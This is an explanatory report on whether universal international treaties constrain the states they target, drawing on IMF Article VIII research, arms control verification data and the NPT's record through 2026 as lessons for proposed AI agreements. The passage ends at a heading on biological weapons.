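# Whether international AI agreements bind the actors they target: what universal treaties and their verification have achieved

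## What it means for a treaty to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates legal duties for the states that accept it. Governments have used treaties to limit weapons for two centuries, and many officials and researchers now want treaties for artificial intelligence (AI) too, covering its use by public bodies, weapons that select their own targets, and the training of the most capable models. Many of these proposals are for universal treaties, which are open to all states and worded to apply to all of them alike. The worry is that such treaties may not affect the target actors, meaning the states, companies or armed groups whose conduct an agreement most needs to change. For example, 180 governments might sign a treaty against some dangerous use of AI, while the five or six with the chips, companies and military programmes to pursue that use do not.

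Whether a treaty binds is partly a legal question, and the law is fairly settled. It is also a question of whether the treaty changes behavior, which political scientists have argued over for thirty years, mostly with evidence from money, trade and weapons.

### Consent

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969 and entered into force in 1980, sets the basic rules. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* says that there is no fixed legal difference between a "treaty", a "convention" and a "protocol", and that a document's legal force depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to create such rights and duties.

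Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds no one. States usually then sign it, but signature does not bind them if the treaty also requires ratification. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines this kind of signature as authenticating the text and expressing a willingness to continue the process. A signatory must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which in most countries requires a vote in the legislature. A state that never signed can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification, so "accession" can serve as the name for every route into a treaty.

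Treaties bind only the states that have ratified them, and ratification is voluntary, according to Simmons's (2010) review of the field, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*. Even a state that ratifies may wait years before the treaty binds it, because each treaty has an entry-into-force rule, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify before it binds anyone.

A state can also join a treaty with reservations, where the treaty permits them, that exclude or modify the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. It can later leave under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets the procedure and notice period. If the treaty has no such clause, Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention allow withdrawal only with every party's consent, or on twelve months' notice if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

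A treaty generally does not bind states that have not joined it, following the legal maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* grounds this rule in the sovereignty and independence of states, but notes that it is not absolute. The main exception is customary international law, meaning practices that states generally follow because they regard them as law. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule that becomes customary law can bind outside states. This route is slow and uncertain because custom is unwritten, as Simmons observes, and international courts rarely get the chance to clarify it. A treaty normally reaches companies only through the domestic law of a state that has joined.

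A target actor can therefore avoid being constrained by a universal treaty in three ways. It can stay out. It can join because the treaty doesn't require it to change anything, either because the obligations match its existing plans or because its reservations have removed the ones that do not. Or it can join, continue the prohibited activity in secret, and count on not being detected. The remedies conflict. Softer terms may bring in a reluctant state, but they also require less of members. Strict terms with inspectors require more, but they give the states that most worry the others a reason to stay out.

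### Screening and constraining

A treaty can have full compliance and still change nothing. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, ten want a certain weapon and stay out of a treaty that bans it. The other 90 never wanted the weapon. They join, and inspectors confirm that all of them comply. Every outsider has the weapon and no member does, but the same ten states would have had it without the treaty. The treaty has only screened the states, meaning that it has separated those that already intended to do what it requires from those that did not.

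In a second case, five of the 90 members wanted the weapon but dropped their plans because they had joined the treaty. Without the treaty, fifteen states would have had the weapon instead of ten. The treaty constrained those five, since they would have acted differently without it. An observer who counts members, outsiders and violations would record the same figures in both cases.

One of the ten outsiders could also join and build the weapon where no inspector looks. Membership would rise to 91 and recorded compliance would stay perfect, so the treaty would appear to have improved.

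So a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty binds. The international lawyer Louis Henkin remarked that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time. In *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, the political scientist Lupu starts from that remark and asks whether states would have behaved the same way anyway.

No world police force enforces most treaties, so in theory states keep to them only while each gains more from complying than from breaking off. In Simmons's account, obstacles that a government faces before it joins, such as a fight in the legislature, screen out governments that don't intend to comply, because they won't bother to overcome them. Consequences that a government would face after a violation, such as retaliation or a ruined reputation, can constrain it, because they may change what is in its interest. Observers mostly see only how states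 behave, not whether screening or constraint produced that behavior.

### The quarrel over Article VIII

The best-known attempt to isolate the effect of a legal promise comes from monetary law. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding treaty obliges members that accept the article to let people pay freely across their borders for imports and other current transactions. Members choose when to accept and cannot formally withdraw their acceptance. The IMF neither rewards them directly for accepting nor punishes them for waiting, which makes the article a fairly clean test. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that members that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely than others to restrict such payments. She attributed the difference to reputation, because a government that broke so public a promise would lose credibility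 with the markets.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalyzed the same data, yearly observations of up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (about 26 percent), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76 percent). But much of the change came before states signed. Among states that would eventually accept the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed, and in those four years they already behaved like signatories. This is partly because the IMF first presses a member to remove its restrictions, and usually urges it to make the legal commitment only after it has done so.

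Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick take it, the healthy do not, and a comparison of the two groups' health afterwards reveals little about the drug. Her solution was to model the decision to sign and the decision to restrict together. Stripped down, the model has two parts:

- tendency to sign = measured factors + u
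- tendency to restrict = measured factors + e

The terms u and e stand for everything the data leave out, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. If u and e are uncorrelated, an ordinary comparison of signatories and non-signatories is sound. If the correlation is negative, unmeasured factors that make a state more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict, and an ordinary comparison would mistake their effect for the treaty's. She estimated the restriction equation separately for each group. The estimated correlation was −0.53 for signatories, a statistically strong result, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be due to chance.

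She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory would be to restrict payments under each group's equation. The difference, which is the effect of the legal promise with selection removed, was 13 percentage points in a state's first year without restrictions and practically nothing from the second year on. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect shown by the standard method. She concluded that Article VIII works largely as a screening device, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that would not comply.

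Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that the treaty article screens, but deny that this is evidence against its also constraining. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, one would expect mostly sincere governments to sign. When those governments meet conditions they did not foresee, they will try harder to comply than uncommitted governments, because their reputations are at stake. The treaty might even explain good behaviour before signature, if governments changed their policies in order to join. Against that last point, Von Stein had found that states were less likely to restrict in the year they signed than in the years that followed, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

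Simmons and Hopkins's reply identifies serious statistical problems in von Stein's model. One variable marks the years after signature, so it perfectly predicts that a state has signed, and a model of this type has no correct estimate when that happens. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that she had changed several things at once. When they kept her model and removed only the correction for selection, the first-year effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, a modest difference. Most of the gap between the two sides' results came from other choices, especially how each had allowed for the time since a state's last restriction.

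For their own analysis, they used matching. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year. For each, they looked for a close match among 1,634 periods without an acceptance, with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated probability of signing. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. As proxies for political will, which von Stein had treated as unmeasurable, they used a country's openness to capital flows and its membership of the world trade system. They found that signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature (95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1).

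It is hard to say which side is right. They measure slightly different things, but von Stein's estimate of 13 points falls well within the interval around 24.2. Each result also depends on an assumption that nobody can check. Von Stein's concerns the statistical distribution of the unmeasured factors. The other side assumes, as it concedes, that no unmeasured factor matters once the twins match. Both find some constraint early on but disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts.

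*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) offers a better test of the same case by examining what happens when a government with different politics inherits the commitment. If Article VIII merely recorded the preferences of the governments that accepted it, its effect should disappear once governments with different preferences take over. Shifts from right to left weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

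It is unclear how far this applies to weapons, because markets can react quickly to a broken monetary promise and no country's survival depends on it. The evidence is less encouraging where survival may be at stake, and scholars have had much the same dispute over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Among the studies of war that Simmons reviews, Benjamin Valentino and colleagues examined 148 international conflicts between 1900 and 2003 and found that ratifying the relevant laws of war made no difference to whether armies deliberately killed civilians. James Morrow, who looked at eight areas of those laws, also found that ratification alone did not improve conduct. But where both enemies had ratified, each was more likely to answer the other's violations in kind, and this reciprocity was associated with better compliance. This is a problem for the actors an AI agreement targets, because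 the mechanism requires both rivals to join, and a state whose main adversary stays out gets little from it.

Alliances, the one kind of security treaty that states depend on for their own defence, have been more reliable, though about 34 percent of those made over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely after a significant change in circumstances, such as a shift in the allies' relative power.

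### Depth

A treaty can have universal membership and perfect compliance and still require almost nothing of its members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, and had inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues thought this inference was unsafe without a measure of depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do.

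"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" compares treaty compliance to the performance of school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and in a rival district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States are similarly selective about treaties and seldom spend years negotiating obligations they expect to break, so compliance alone does not show that a treaty changed their behaviour.

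The formal version is a model in which two states agree to lower their tariffs. Each gains if both comply, but could gain more for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying, so deeper treaties need the threat of longer punishment to deter cheating. In the worked example, where tariffs start at 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. On this view, a treaty may lack enforcement because it requires little of its members.

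Some evidence from arms control supported them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded an interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels. Its successor, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which capped the size of warships, restricted its parties much more, and several of them cheated. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser were each about a fifth larger than announced, and according to one historian, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

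Oil tankers are an instructive case. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could watch, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 negotiators switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which are expensive but easy for port inspectors to see. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although owners had strong reasons to avoid the expense. This was a deep obligation, and it constrained the actors it targeted after negotiators had tied it to visible equipment and a costly penalty.

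If deep cooperation needs enforcement, universal treaties may have to be shallower. Downs and colleagues suggest that this could be why many deeply cooperative arrangements have few members, while those with many members tend to be shallow. They add that nobody knows whether states have to choose between depth and broad membership.

One weakness in their argument is that a treaty's depth can change over time. A promise that requires nothing of a government when it joins may require a great deal of its successor, once a rival has armed or the forbidden technology has become cheap. The Article VIII finding of Grieco and colleagues is direct evidence for this, because the commitment continued to restrain governments whose politics differed from those of the government that had made it. On this reading, a treaty that only records what a government already intends can still be worth having, because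 those intentions may change. Some deep arms agreements also lacked enforcement provisions, including the treaties that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and then cut long-range arsenals. Downs and colleagues admit these cases but hesitate to count them, because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time and nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties.

### Levels of verification

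Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties comply and judging it. Treaties vary widely in how much verification they provide for. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body such as the IAEA has rights of access and can confirm what states report. The second is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks. The third is consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding procedure follows. The lowest level has no oversight, and it is the largest group, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements.

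They also found that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures are rough. They come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked through the university's datasets. Counting treaties gives a minor regional accord the same weight as a global ban. The boundaries between levels are also debatable. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, though the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check compliance. Such unilateral monitoring, which does not need the other state's cooperation, can supply evidence even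 where a treaty's text provides for none, so states can still check compliance with some treaties in the bottom group.

They explain the break by arguing that states accept inspectors only when they have some trust in each other and are also highly vulnerable to each other, and that this combination ended as relations soured after the Cold War. That may be right, but a tally by decade cannot test it. The 1990s could as easily be the exception, a burst of treaty-making that followed the end of one rivalry. A state that complies fully may also refuse inspection, because the access that would prove its compliance can show a rival where it is weak.

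## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: near-universal membership with inspections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms agreement, and a permanent body of inspectors. It is one of the more likely universal weapons treaties to have constrained the actors it targets.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four states had them at the time and nine have them now, although dozens have the money and engineers to build them. No state has produced a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty and under inspection, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. How much of this restraint the treaty caused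 is disputed.

### The bargain

The NPT has two classes of member. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and, under Article VI, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, opens its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. In return it gets access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Membership is nearly universal, but the treaty requires inspections only of the non-nuclear states.

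The superpowers wanted this arrangement. China's first nuclear test in 1964 had surprised them both, and they began working together to stop more states from following. France and China joined only in 1992. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely after an intense American campaign. As part of it, the State Department arranged flights and hotels for the leaders of Pacific island states so that they could vote in New York.

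### What brought reluctant states in

Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified the treaty quickly because they were at peace with their neighbours, had no great nuclear ambitions and wanted American fuel for research reactors. They would probably have accepted less in return. The states that might have built weapons needed more persuading. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models how the nuclear powers persuaded them, treating the regime as a contract in which the nuclear powers compensate other states for giving up the right to arm.

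In the model, each state has one main rival. The intensity of the rivalry, z, measures how much a nuclear weapon would be worth to the state, and c is the cost of building one. If both rivals disarm, each gets 0, and if both arm, each loses c. A state that arms alone gains z − c, while its unarmed rival loses z. The nuclear powers offer a reward for joining the treaty and disarming, and threaten a sanction, d, against states that stay out and a separate penalty for members caught cheating. A member that cheats escapes detection with probability q.

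A state joins only if the reward and the threatened sanction together outweigh what it gives up, and it stays honest only if cheating would leave it no better off. For a given d, the offer that just meets both conditions is:

- reward for joining = z − c − d
- penalty for cheating = (z − c) × q/(1 − q) + d

Suppose z is 10, c is 4 and d is 2. The reward then has to be 4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 8 is enough to deter cheating. If they catch only one in five, the penalty has to be 26.

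The second formula also implies that a harsher sanction on outsiders raises the penalty that the nuclear powers must threaten against members that cheat, even though it reduces the reward they must offer. The sanction brings in states that would rather have stayed out, and these are the hardest members to keep in compliance. Pressure to join can therefore bring a treaty closer to universal membership while making it harder to enforce. Verdier connects the need for a higher penalty to the argument of Downs and colleagues that deeper cooperation requires more enforcement.

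States differ in their compliance costs (z), so the nuclear powers must also choose between a single treaty and separate deals. A single treaty takes only one negotiation, but it has to offer every member as much as the most reluctant one requires. Separate deals can offer each state only what it requires, but each deal has to be negotiated. In Verdier's solution, the arrangement with the lowest total cost has three tiers. States with low compliance costs get the treaty alone, those with intermediate costs get the treaty and a private deal, and those with the highest costs stay outside and face sanctions.

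The history fits this reasonably well. Norway, which had an American guarantee through NATO, gave up the nuclear option much earlier than neutral Sweden, which kept a weapons programme until 1972. The Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, had told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build weapons quickly but did not want to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. The treaty addressed that worry by binding West Germany too. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for bombs after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil when they became independent, joined the treaty after American mediation and financial help.

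Verdier also tested the model on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified during the period he studied. In any given year, a state that had not yet ratified was 41 percent less likely to do so if it had a long-running rivalry with a neighbour, and 71 percent more likely if a superpower had a formal duty to defend it. Richer and larger states, which could more easily afford a weapon, were slower to join. American aid made little difference. The number of existing members also made little difference, which counts against the idea that states joined because everyone else had. Ratification by a state's neighbours seemed to make it more likely to join, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

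The result on guarantees is less solid than it looks, because it does not appear in the simplest version of the test. It appears only when Verdier separates out the members of the Rio Pact, an American alliance with Latin American states. Those members were 57 percent less likely to ratify than others, and he has no ready explanation for the exception.

A second test concerns nuclear supply. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree on a list of controlled goods. But France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the United States, Canada and Australia opposed, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the periods before and after. Verdier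 credits the recovery to the restored controls and stricter inspections, but it also coincided with the end of the Cold War. He drops his Cold War variable from this test because it overlaps with the changes in supply controls, so the data cannot show which of them mattered.

Other scholars doubt that alliances did much. The leading sceptic in Potter (2010), *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, a review of the research, is the political scientist Etel Solingen. She found little correlation between how reliable the American guarantee to Japan seemed and how interested Japan was in nuclear weapons. Superpower commitments to North Korea, Iraq, Israel and Pakistan did not persuade those states to give up the bomb either. However, Verdier explains when a state ratified the treaty, while Solingen explains whether it wanted weapons, so a guarantee could have led a state to ratify sooner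 without changing its nuclear plans.

### The states that stayed out

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. In Verdier's terms, their rivalries meant they would have given up too much by joining. India and Pakistan feared each other, India also bordered nuclear-armed China, and Israel had hostile neighbours on several sides. The treaty's cut-off date was a further obstacle, because India first tested in 1974 and could join only by disarming, while China had tested ten years earlier and could keep its arsenal as a member.

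The penalties for staying out were also lighter than the model requires. After the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted good relations with both India and Pakistan. President Jimmy Carter exempted India from nuclear sanctions, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan full military aid. When the two countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year.

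Some holdouts later joined the treaty. South Africa built nuclear weapons outside it, began to dismantle them, and then joined in 1991. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities in 1994. Each of these target actors did reverse its policy, but before it joined. Von Stein found the same pattern with the IMF's Article VIII. The prospect of membership may still have encouraged the change.

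### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They begin with a declaration. Each non-nuclear member signs an agreement with the agency, reports all its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. From then on it keeps accounts for each plant and reports what comes in and goes out. The central calculation is simple:

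- material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 109, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge whether the gap is larger than normal error would explain. It also has to consider whether the missing amount is large enough to matter, and for weapons-grade uranium it treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

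Inspectors then visit to compare the state's records with the material on site. They count and weigh items and take samples, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved anything. How often they visit depends on how quickly the material could be used in a weapon. They should check highly enriched uranium every month (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The treaty has no penalties of its own, but if the agency's 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

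This system is good at catching a state that takes material out of a declared plant, but it was much weaker against a state that built a second plant without declaring it. The IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a declaration (what the state has reported is true) from its completeness (the state has left nothing out). Until the 1990s, inspectors in practice checked mainly correctness, and they had to arrange the timing and scope of inspections with each government in advance.

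### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the treaty when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Saddam Hussein's government responded with a secret weapons programme that employed some 7,000 people and stayed hidden for nearly a decade. Some of the work went on next to buildings that inspectors visited. The Gulf War of 1991 stopped the programme, which years of inspections had failed to do. Coalition forces afterwards found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to CSIS, and experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

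The agency changed its methods as a result. Between 1991 and 1993 its board confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including research and equipment manufacture, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. CSIS counted 133 countries that had concluded an Additional Protocol. But each state is free to refuse the protocol, so the closest scrutiny falls on the states that have agreed to it. Even with these changes, the IAEA largely missed the Al-Kibar facility in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007.

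North Korea joined the treaty but cheated, and inspections helped to expose its nuclear programme. A 1994 agreement with the United States seemed for a time to have settled the matter, but in 2003 North Korea withdrew from the treaty, and it is still the only state to have done so. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself judges that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

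North Korea's withdrawal is some evidence that inspections matter, since, as CSIS argues, a government that did not mind them would have had no reason to leave. But North Korea had already made much of its progress toward a bomb while it was a member, and although its exit warned other governments, they did not stop it. The treaty made it harder for a determined state to build a bomb but did not prevent it.

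### Iran

Iran is still legally an NPT member, but the IAEA can no longer verify most of its nuclear activity. Iran insists that its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, when the agency's reports began to detail its secret nuclear work. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions after Iran ignored its demands. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions, and IAEA inspectors verified Iran's compliance with it. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

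On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The next day Israel began a twelve-day air war in which the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes in mid-November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

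Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first war. Before that war, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency is supposed to check such material every month but has not been able to since June 2025. It has also never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Iran has allowed visits to undamaged sites, most recently the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026.

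On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council again (Davenport and Rostampour, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and because both have a veto in the council, it is unlikely to act. The same procedure led to sanctions in 2006, but by 2026 the major powers no longer agreed about Iran. The inspectors' findings therefore have force only when those powers agree about the state in question.

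Iran says it is refusing inspectors access because their work could help its enemies, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Its government says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack the sites. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the partisan Iranian outlet ABNA24, adds the fear that inspectors' information would help to select new targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical barrier to access. Iran's worry is hard to dismiss, since two states have bombed facilities that were under safeguards. But a government that had moved its uranium to a secret site would give the same explanation, and only inspectors could tell the two situations apart.

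Iran might now formally withdraw from the treaty. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, describes growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, a powerful clerical body. Ebrahim Azizi, head of the parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November 2026 that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership had decided to leave, according to the news agency Fars. The leadership has not made that decision. Freedom Bunker's *Powerful Iranian Clerical Body Declares Exiting Nuclear Treaty A 'National Demand'* (2026) includes a warning from one Iranian diplomat, Mohammad Mehdi Shahriari, that leaving in wartime would in effect mean pursuing a bomb and would escalate the conflict. If that view prevails, the treaty still constrains Iran to some extent, because leaving would look like announcing an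 intent to build a bomb, though this is a much weaker constraint than inspection.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members hold a conference roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied.

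At the 2026 review conference, the main obstacle to agreement was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats interviewed for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

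The draft had already lost most of its content on disarmament. Despite their many disagreements, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less. References to "no first use" and to a successor to the New START treaty disappeared, along with criticism of states modernising or expanding their arsenals. Non-nuclear members complained, as they have for decades, and the same frustration had led many of them to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons in 2017. The nuclear powers are the target actors for the treaty's disarmament commitments, and nobody has the means to make them comply.

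The failed conference changed no state's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out, and no member withdrew after the failures of 2015 and 2022. Members will next review the treaty in 2031.

### Whether membership changed behaviour

Screening complicates any estimate of the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, the most advanced attempt to deal with this problem. Fuhrmann and Lupu used data from 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified, based on a range of measured factors. They then matched observations of members with very similar observations of non-members and ran a regression on the matched sample.

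Fuhrmann and Lupu put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for states outside the treaty and 1.14 percent for members. If each year were independent of the last, about 50 percent of non-members and 11 percent of members would pursue a weapon within ten years. In practice, a government that wants the bomb one year usually wants it the next, so the ten-year figures only give a sense of scale. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to acquire a weapon.

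Earlier research was less favourable. Fuhrmann and Lupu list 13 quantitative studies, of which six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This is partly a data problem, because governments hide their weapons programmes and researchers disagree about when they began or ended. There are also so few cases that recoding one or two can change a result.

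More fundamentally, matching cannot account for hidden intentions, a problem that also arose in the dispute over Article VIII. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to conceal it. Members that never wanted them therefore look the same in the data as members deterred by inspections and the threat of sanctions. The second group may include states where a later government regretted joining but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. CSIS suspects that this makes it impossible to identify the treaty's effect statistically.

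The bias could run in either direction. If governments with hidden nuclear ambitions tended to stay out, Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures overstate the treaty's effect. If such governments joined for cover, as Iraq's behaviour suggests some did, the figures understate it, because the members include extra would-be proliferators. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured factors would have to be very strong to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably had some effect, but their calculation is much less help in judging whether the effect was as large as they estimated.

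Historical research tends to give the treaty a smaller role. Solingen studied nine states and found that most of those that stayed non-nuclear had made that choice before they ratified. Potter's work on the former Soviet republics treats the NPT as a secondary influence. Ukraine's leaders feared economic collapse and the loss of Crimea to a separatist movement. Nuclear weapons seemed of little use against either danger, and the leaders knew that keeping them would mean losing foreign money and technology. Kazakhstan was in less of a hurry and saw the weapons as bargaining chips. Belarus's leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought them immoral. The treaty may still have mattered indirectly in these cases, because it gave Washington a standard to press for and the republics a recognised status to accept.

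Of the studies Potter reviews, Philipp Bleek's may come closest to reconciling the two sides. Bleek found that membership had no effect on whether states started weapons programmes, but that members which had started one were less likely to finish it. This is roughly what one would expect if inspections make a programme slower and riskier without changing what a government wants. The finding also fits the record of the five members that CSIS lists as having tried to cheat: Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea. Only North Korea has built a bomb, and it left the treaty before testing one. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, however, because a war ended Iraq's programme and an Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's reactor.

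## Biological and chemical weapons: two universal bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon for every party. Neither has a privileged group like the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers, and they have almost the same number of members, 189 and 193 states. They differ mainly in verification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 500 staff and can inspect factories and arsenals. The biological convention has a support office of a few people in Geneva, which organises meetings and collects voluntary reports.

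Both conventions ban substances according to their purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and a factory may make phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War, as an ingredient for plastics. The same substances become illegal if someone intends them as weapons or holds more than peaceful work can justify. This wording stops a state from evading the ban by inventing a new agent, but an inspector who finds a suspicious substance has to work out what it is for.

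### Why the biological ban has no inspectors

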